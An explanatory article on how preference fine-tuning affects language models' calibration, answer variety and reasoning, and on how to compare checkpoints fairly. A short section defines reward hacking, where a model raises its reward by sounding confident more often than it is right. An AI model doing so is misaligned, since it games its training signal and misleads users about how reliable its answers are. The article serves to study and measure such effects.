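# When preference fine-tuning degrades abstract reasoning and calibration in language models

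## What preference fine-tuning does to a language model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer starts with a language model that already writes fluent text, collects judgments about which of two or more answers to a request is better, and adjusts the model to make the better kind of answer more likely. Some of these judgments come from people and the rest from other language models. The method helps make assistants much more helpful and pleasant to use. But since 2022 researchers have also reported that some tuned models are overconfident, give nearly the same answer each time to requests that have many good ones, or do worse on certain tasks than the models they came from.

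### Why training on prediction favours honest probabilities

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) therefore write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

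A base model is trained only to predict the next token. At each token, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. Suppose a certain opening is followed by "rain" in 60 per cent of real texts and by "sun" in the other 40. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. At 0.7 the average loss is 0.696, and at 0.9 it is 0.984, because the model then has a very high loss whenever the next word is "sun".

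Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a short general argument. If we take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability and scale their probabilities up or down together, the slope of the loss equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true share of the training text. If there is a gap, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, so training has not yet minimized it.

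Users usually care about the meaning of an answer, not its exact wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to meanings. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one answer, counting all its phrasings, but is right on only 60 per cent of such questions. It could lower its loss by shifting probability away from every phrasing of that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that real training reaches this point. They expect this only where the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, which is plausible for a question about a capital city and much less so for a long calculation. The argument covers any training on prediction loss, including supervised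 fine-tuning. It gives no reason to expect calibration after the later stages of training, but doesn't rule it out.

### The stages of training

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the developer trained the model on the statistics of language rather than on the user's goal. Post-training is everything done after the base model is trained to close that gap.

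Preference fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. The loss is the same prediction loss as in pretraining, but applied only to the answer's tokens. People wrote most of the early examples, and other models now write most of them. The model sees a single answer to copy for each request, so it gets no information about which other answers would have been worse.

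Preference fine-tuning trains a language model using judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers as the judges would, then tunes the language model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

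Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the standard stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open set of post-training methods, introduced the name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. *DéjàQ* (2026) defines the reward as 1 or 0.

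The amounts of data have changed a good deal. OpenAI built the assistant InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3*. The table's Tülu 3 figures come from Lambert, and its Olmo 3 figures come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*.

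| Stage | Signal | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | An answer to imitate | About 13,000 prompts | About 1 million examples | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference fine-tuning | Which answer is better | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for reinforcement learning | About 1 million pairs | About 200,000 pairs |
| RLVR | An automatic check | None | About 10,000 prompts | About 105,000 prompts |

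To attribute a loss to preference fine-tuning, a researcher needs to compare the model just before that stage with the model just after it. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the effect of all of post-training, and the order of its stages varies. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT, RLVR, SFT again, and then a mixture of RLVR and preference tuning. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then train a single model to reproduce their behavior, as Lambert describes. Base models have also now seen assistant-style text before post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the last part of Olmo 3's base training.

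### The objective and the DPO loss

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of one point gives about 73 per cent. Because only the gaps matter, the scores have no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer counts as correct.

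Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to do the following:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt from the tuning set and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, meaning the score that the reward model gives to that answer.
- E is the average over prompts and over the answers the model writes.
- π stands for the probabilities that the model under tuning assigns to answers. π_ref stands for those of a reference model that stays fixed, normally the model as SFT left it.
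- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the tuned model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree.
- β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the model close to the reference and a small one lets it chase reward.

If tuning raises the probability of some answer from 0.1 to 0.3, each draw of that answer adds β times log 3, or about 1.1β, to the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the model from settling on single high-reward answers. How much variety it can preserve depends on the solution of the objective and on the size of β. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement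 Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, add that without the penalty a model may drift into gibberish that scores well. Developers don't always keep it, and Olmo 3's RLVR stage ran with no KL penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can pursue the same objective without training a reward model and without drawing new answers during tuning. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

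−log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss compares two changes: how much more likely the preferred answer has become since the reference model, and how much more likely the rejected one has. Say tuning doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on the next adjustment.

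### What the tuning gains

Preference fine-tuning has large benefits. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

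Those comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the preference stage is between InstructGPT and the SFT model of the same size, where InstructGPT had a win rate of about 73 per cent.

In the same experiments, the model did worse after RLHF than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary prediction training into the RLHF stage, and labelers liked the answers just as much. So nobody seriously proposes giving up the tuning, but researchers still need to find out which abilities it weakens and whether developers can preserve them.

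### Calibration, variety and reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the familiar example of a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, one who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

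Variety is how much a model's answers would differ if it were given the same request many times. If someone asks for a dinner idea every evening and always gets "mushroom risotto", the answers lack variety, even if each one is a good suggestion. When a question has one right answer, losing variety can be an improvement, because the lost answers may be wrong ones.

Reasoning on unfamiliar problems means working from the rules the problem gives, even when they differ from the usual ones. For example, a card player who is told that the lowest card now wins has to stop leading her aces. This may be harder for someone who knows the ordinary game very well than for a beginner.

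A preference judgment compares a few answers to one prompt, which is too little to reveal any of these properties. OpenAI's labelers ranked the answers, scored each one from 1 to 7 for quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as failing to follow the instruction, making up facts or giving harmful advice. But calibration is only visible across many questions, and the labelers did not see the model's probabilities. The reward model has the same limitation, because its scores express the odds that a judge will prefer an answer, not the odds that the answer is true. The judgments are also noisy, since labelers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time.

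Labelers saw several answers to the same prompt, but they ranked the answers against one another, and a ranking gives a set no credit for containing several different good answers. In a story-writing comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, a language model acting as judge preferred the stories of two finished Olmo 3 assistants to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, yet the assistants' stories were 63 per cent less varied in meaning. Both assistants had been through SFT, DPO and RLVR, so the figures don't show which stage was responsible. They do show that a preference score can come close to its maximum while variety falls by more than half.

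How preference fine-tuning affects reasoning depends a lot on the prompts. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 46 per cent asked for free writing and another 20 per cent were brainstorming or chat. Mathematics and logic had no separate category. Developers can choose different prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues report that their preference pairs improved Olmo 3's reasoning beyond what SFT alone had achieved. Even so, a preference between two solutions gives a model little information about kinds of problems missing from the tuning set.

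### Reward hacking, mode collapse and distribution narrowing

Researchers have three main candidates for why tuning might damage these properties.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. A reward model only approximates human judgment, so if it scores confident answers more highly, a language model can increase its reward by sounding confident more often than it is right.

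Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates probability on one or a few answers to a prompt that has many good ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes how reinforcement learning tends to push predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) contrasts this with matching predictions to how often each possible answer occurs.

Distribution narrowing means that a model performs worse on inputs unlike its tuning data because those data cover a narrow range of tasks or styles. A narrow set of SFT examples could have the same effect, so it isn't specific to preference judgments.

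Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's answers to a single prompt, while distribution narrowing is a loss of ability on kinds of prompts missing from the tuning data. Mode collapse can occur even on the kinds of prompts the developer tuned on. For example, an assistant might tell everyone the same joke even though its tuning data were full of jokes. An assistant with distribution narrowing might still tell many different jokes but have become worse at reading old legal documents because the tuning set contained none. Unlike reward hacking, mode collapse does not require a flawed reward. Even if a reward model scores every answer correctly, its scores don't specify how often the language model should give each one.

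## Choosing the models and prompts to compare

Researchers can check whether tuning has damaged a model by giving two models the same test and comparing their scores. The models they choose determine what they can conclude from a difference, and careless choices of prompts or scoring can produce a large difference that has little to do with the models' abilities.

### What each pair of models can show

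Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. Researchers use four main comparisons.

| Comparison | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against released model | Post-training as a whole changed the result | Which stage was responsible |
| Checkpoint just before preference fine-tuning (usually the SFT model) against the one just after | That preference stage changed the result | Whether the method or its data was responsible |
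| Two training runs that differ only in reward or data | The reward or the data caused the change | Whether other models would respond the same way |
| Successive releases | The developer's changes, taken together, altered the result | Which change was responsible |

Comparing only the first and last models can hide a loss that later training repaired. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 94.4 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, after SFT. Its accuracy fell to 92.4 per cent after DPO, then rose to 95.1 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Comparing only the SFT and final models would show a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

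To isolate the preference stage, a researcher also has to know the order of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an open model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO, so the effect of DPO should be measured from the reinforcement learning checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's Instruct SFT checkpoint started from the Think SFT checkpoint. Comparing the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the base model therefore measures two rounds of SFT.

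Released checkpoints are also a selected sample. The Olmo team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and used its own benchmark suite to choose among the resulting models. A version that did badly on those benchmarks had little chance of release, so any remaining losses are more likely to appear on tests that the team didn't use.

Two runs that differ in only one respect give the best evidence of a cause. In an SFT experiment, Ettinger and colleagues added examples of following precise instructions to a small mix of reasoning data. The score on IFEval, which tests this skill, rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Apart from chance differences between runs, the added examples must have caused both changes.

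It is hard to change only one thing, though. The same team ran reinforcement learning from both the SFT model and the DPO model, and the run from the DPO model ended with higher scores on most tests. But the team had filtered the training prompts separately for each starting model, so the runs also differed in their data. The team then trained the SFT model on the prompts filtered for the DPO model and found that the choice of prompts made little difference.

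Outsiders rarely know everything that changed between successive releases. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is an exception, because it was made by extending the reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the longer run is the obvious explanation. A commercial update may combine new data, a new reward and a new base model, so a drop in calibration is a reason to investigate but can't be attributed to preference fine-tuning in particular.

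### Why most evidence compares base and released models

Many developers publish a base model and a finished assistant but no checkpoints in between. Some assistants have no released base model, including Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own. *Represented but misread* covers six open base models, but the developers released a checkpoint after every training stage for only three of them (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus).

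*Coopshift* (2026) uses seven model families with separate base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints. Four of them (OLMo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2 and Zephyr) used DPO for the preference stage, and the versions in the study have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Evidence on the effect of each training stage therefore comes mostly from small models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

Even so, these families are the best place to look for an effect of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints to trace where variety disappears. When the developer also publishes its data and code, other researchers can repeat a stage with one change. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes such an experiment with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A treated model and a control differed in their training text, and both then went through SFT, DPO and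 RLVR with identical settings.

### How prompts can create a gap

A base model continues text and a released assistant answers requests, so the same prompt may suit one much better than the other. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their released, instruction-tuned versions. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. The score was pass@20, the share of problems a model solved in at least one of 20 attempts.

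On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Munjal and colleagues first asked the models to reason step by step without any worked examples (a "zero-shot" prompt). Seven of the eight base models did better than their tuned versions. The gap was largest for Llama3-70B, where the base model solved 90.82 per cent and the tuned model 58.15. With eight worked examples in the prompt, that tuned model's score rose to 91.51 and the gap shrank from 32.67 points to 3.86. Four of the tuned models now led their base models, by 1.2 to 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models match or exceed base models only when they have examples, although the other four still trailed by 1.3 to 3.9 points.

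Eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic that it has lost, so lost arithmetic can't explain most of the zero-shot gap. The tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 84.8 per cent of the problems without examples and 85.8 per cent with them, while the tuned trillion-parameter Kimi K2 rose from 67.6 to 95.8 per cent. Without examples, Kimi K2 was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scorer accepted, since it is unlikely that the much smaller model was better at word problems.

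Munjal and colleagues also tested the two groups of models under different conditions. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The base models wrote freely, and a small language model then extracted their answers.

The base and tuned models were also sampled differently. Each of a base model's 20 attempts started with a different first token, which made the attempts varied. The tuned models were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which leaves so little randomness in the choice of each token that nearly all the attempts will be the same. This matters a great deal for pass@20. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, but 20 copies of one attempt leave it at 20 per cent. Sampling can't explain the whole gap, because the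 study describes the same settings for tuned models with and without examples, but the scores still compare two whole procedures and not just two sets of weights.

### What the harder tests add

Math-Perturb Hard contains 279 problems based on Math-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, but changed so that the usual solution method fails. The tuned Kimi K2 fell from 94.2 per cent on the original set to 76.3 on the altered one, and the tuned Llama3-70B fell from 59.8 to 22.2. Munjal and colleagues take the drops as a sign that tuned models rely on familiar patterns. They may be right, but they report no base model scores on the altered problems, so we can't tell whether the base models would have fallen as far.

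The size of the drop also depends on the program that grades the answers. For the tuned Qwen3-14B, it was 38 points with one grader and 16 with another. On the original Math-500, the same model scored 10.8 points below its base version with one grader and 0.8 points below with the other. One of the graders marked a correct "1/4" wrong because the model had used a slightly different typesetting command for the fraction.

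MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, gives better evidence of a real loss. When the prompt had no examples, the base models beat the tuned models in six of the eight pairs. With one worked example, the base models led in seven pairs, by 19.1 points for Llama3-70B. So the lack of examples can't fully explain the tuned models' lower scores.

These results are still open to doubt. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, and 20 varied guesses will often include the right one. The tuned Kimi K2 scored 10.7 points above its base model on laboratory calculations but 28.3 points below it on diagnosis, roughly the pattern that lucky guessing would produce. The results may also contain a copying error, because the zero-shot scores for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B match to two decimal places in six of seven categories.

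The experiments show that a ranking of base and tuned models can depend on the prompt, and that researchers shouldn't assume tuned models are better. They don't show that tuning damaged reasoning. Even a fair comparison would have measured the effect of post-training as a whole, and Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claim about its parts.

Giving both models the same wording isn't always fair either. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that tuned models do worse without their chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. But some base models may do better without one. A sensible design tests each model in its usual format and again in a shared plain format with worked examples. Those examples carry cues about style as well as content, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through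 a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts base models with two versions of the same three examples, one with the original lists and emphasis marks and one without. It is especially important to separate the template's effect from the effect of tuning when measuring calibration.

The form of the question can matter more than the tuning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested what models know about the US population, such as how many people of a given age have used marijuana. The best average score was 22 out of 100 when the researchers read the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, and 41 when they asked the model for the percentage directly. Tuning helped some models and hurt others, with no large effect overall.

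### Other sources of false differences

A scoring program has to find the answer in a model's text before marking it, and tuning often changes where the answer appears. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied this in models trained by RLVR directly from a base model, with no preference stage. In one pair of models, the base model tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the trained model put the letter in a box. On the same 500 pairs of outputs, the measured score rose by 30.6 points with a program that read only boxes, rose by 1.0 with one that also accepted letters in the text, and fell by 1.8 with one that looked for a line starting "Answer:".

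Across four 7-billion-parameter pairs, 82 per cent of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from format, but almost none did in a 32-billion-parameter pair. The error can also favour the base model. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, Lyu's program reported a 19-point loss because training had moved the answers to places the program didn't read. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option a model mentioned as its answer. The scorer penalized models that named their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, which gave the fine-tuned model a false 29.8-point advantage. The warning sign is that the program finds answers much more often in one model's outputs than in the other's.

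Refusals cause a similar problem. Lyu's program marks any output without a readable answer as wrong, which is common practice. If a tuned model responds to a dosage question by telling the user to see a doctor, the program scores the response the same as an arithmetic error. Leaving those questions out doesn't solve this, because the remaining ones may be easier. If missing answers cluster in subjects such as medicine or law, that is a sign that the score partly measures caution.

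Temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15 per cent in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who recommend using the best setting for each model. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. A shared temperature shows how training changed the model's behavior under fixed conditions, while separate temperatures show what each model can do at its best. If a loss disappears when the temperature changes, it probably isn't a loss of ability.

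Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, which can raise a tuned model's score and hide a real loss. Karouzos and colleagues found that in six of their fifteen tests, 7 to 30 per cent of the items overlapped with Olmo 3's post-training data. The usual sign of a leak is a gain that disappears on newer questions. LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7 per cent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 20.7 per cent for its base model. On the 2025 edition, LIMR scored 7.8 per cent and the base model 8.7 per cent.

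A token limit can cut off an answer before the model finishes it. Models that reason at length need a higher limit, and *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) notes that this makes it unfair to compare them with base models. But base models can also reach the limit, because some never stop generating text. In Lyu's study, almost all the outputs of one small base model ran to the limit. Many answers that end exactly at the maximum length are a sign of this problem.

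Finally, some differences are due to chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs. Changing the hardware moved some scores by up to 8 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues left one rival model out of their tables because it scored 16.1 on AIME 2025 in their setup, while its developer had reported 43.3.

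### What to hold fixed

- List every training stage between the two checkpoints, in order, with its data.
- Use the same questions for both models, and include some written after the training data was collected.
- Use the same instructions and worked examples. Test with and without examples, and report results in each model's usual format separately.
- Match the temperature, the other sampling settings and the number of attempts. Then repeat the test at each model's recommended temperature.
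- Set one token limit, high enough that few answers reach it, and report how many do.
- Apply one answer-extraction program to both models. Report how often it finds an answer in each, and score the same outputs again with a second program.
- Count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately.
- Keep the software and hardware the same, and run small tests at least ten times.
- Save every output and compare the models question by question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, recommend this because the same change in a total score can come from new answers or from answers that the model could already produce.

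## Measuring calibration before and after tuning

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The researcher asks the model the same questions before and after tuning, groups each version's answers by confidence, and checks how often the answers in each group are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most current benchmarks already provide what this measurement requires.

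### Choosing a confidence measure

| Measure | How to get it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Read the probability that the model gives to the letter of each option | Works best when the whole answer is one token |
| P(True) | Show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true" | Depends heavily on the prompt |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "very high" | Depends on wording, and on how the model has learned to talk about doubt |
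| Agreement among samples | Draw many answers and take the share that agree with the most common one | Needs many runs, and a rule for deciding which answers mean the same |

A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another, so a comparison has to use the same measure for both checkpoints. Stated confidence is usually the only one users see. Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions but are hard to interpret for free-form answers. For example, the probability of the exact text "Washington" is low if the model might equally write "George Washington, the first US president".

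### Drawing the diagram and computing the scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those (80 per cent) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 24 of those (60 per cent) are right.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group, or bin, against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both points in this example fall below it, so the model is overconfident.

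Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

- n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers.
- acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that are right.
- conf_m is the average confidence in the bin.
- Σ means adding up over all the bins.

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. On average, the model's confidence is 11 percentage points away from its accuracy.

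The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't use bins, and lower is better. At 0.95 confidence, a right answer has a squared difference of 0.0025 and a wrong one has 0.9025. The model in the example has a Brier score of 0.207.

### What ECE hides

The example model gets 72 of its 100 answers right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

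| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.207 |
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.192 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the last has a better Brier score because its confidence figures separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. But it also improves when a model gets more answers right, so a rise in accuracy after tuning can hide a loss of calibration. A researcher therefore needs both scores.

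The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.85 and are right 95 per cent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 85 per cent of the time. With bins 10 points wide, the ECE is 0.10. With bins 20 points wide, both halves fall into the same bin, the errors cancel, and the ECE is zero.

Some researchers sort answers into confidence bins of equal width, and others put an equal number of answers in each bin. Neither method works well when a model gives the same confidence for many answers. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Equal-width bins would put all of those answers in the top bin, while equal-count bins would have to split them arbitrarily.

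Small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin at 80 per cent confidence. The bin's accuracy will differ from 80 per cent by nearly 10 points on average, through chance alone. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these differences don't cancel out across bins. Both checkpoints should therefore answer the same number of questions, and any difference in their ECE should be reported with error bars.

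### Early comparisons

The best-known before-and-after result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training. They cover part of MMLU and use the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. The two models did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so the plots can't show which stage caused the change.

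*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had given similar evidence a year earlier. Its Anthropic researchers mainly studied base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Calibration usually improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

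"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated even when the model judged its own answers. With no examples, it was poorly calibrated and tended to stay close to 50 per cent. Testing the base model without examples could therefore underestimate how well calibrated it was before tuning.

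In a brief experiment, models tuned by RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests. This suggests that tuning had inflated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared ways of getting confidence estimates from five tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions covered trivia, school science and common misconceptions. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Most of the companies behind the models didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed.

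Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from sampled answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 from the sampled answers and 0.024 from its stated probabilities. On science questions, stating a probability for one guess lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.219 to 0.201, but giving four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.056. Among the exceptions, Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess on the science questions was worse calibrated than its sampled estimate. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't improve calibration.

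The researchers also compared Llama-2-70B's token probabilities before and after tuning, and found that calibration generally got worse. Their results show that a tuned model's stated confidence can be more reliable than its probabilities. But they didn't ask the base model to state its confidence, so the results don't show whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

### Separating the tuning from the chat template

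Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat template. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The table gives results for two of the six models, based on answer-token probabilities.

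| Model | Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| | Tuned, chat template | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| | Tuned, chat template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |

Across the six models, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Tuning increased ECE in every model, from 2.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32.2 for Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average ECE increase would be 9.3 points.

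Gemma 3 4B's final ECE of 0.42 is almost equal to its error rate, as we would expect from a model that gives nearly 100 per cent confidence to every answer it picks. This also casts doubt on Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' statement that they scored the probabilities of all four options. With that method, a model with complete confidence and this error rate would have an ECE of about 0.21. The published figures look like scores for the chosen answer only.

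The sample may also have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracy figures in this experiment match multiples of 1/285 to two decimal places, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.04 or 0.05, so much of the base models' average of 0.06 is probably noise. Chance can't plausibly explain a 13-point rise. The template's effect is less certain, although it went in the same direction in all six models.

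### Asking the model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how confident they were, using P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They presented each of the four options as the answer, whether or not the model would have picked it. For the last row of the table, they moved the proposed answer from the assistant's turn to the user's.

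| Average ECE over six models | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer from the assistant | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat template, answer from the user | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Tuned models did worse than base models on all three measures when the answer appeared as their own. The values are so high partly because of the test's design. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 per cent, but the average totals ranged from about 198 to 315 per cent when the options appeared as the assistant's answers. A total of 300 per cent means an average confidence of 75 per cent in answers that are right 25 per cent of the time, which makes the ECE at least 0.50.

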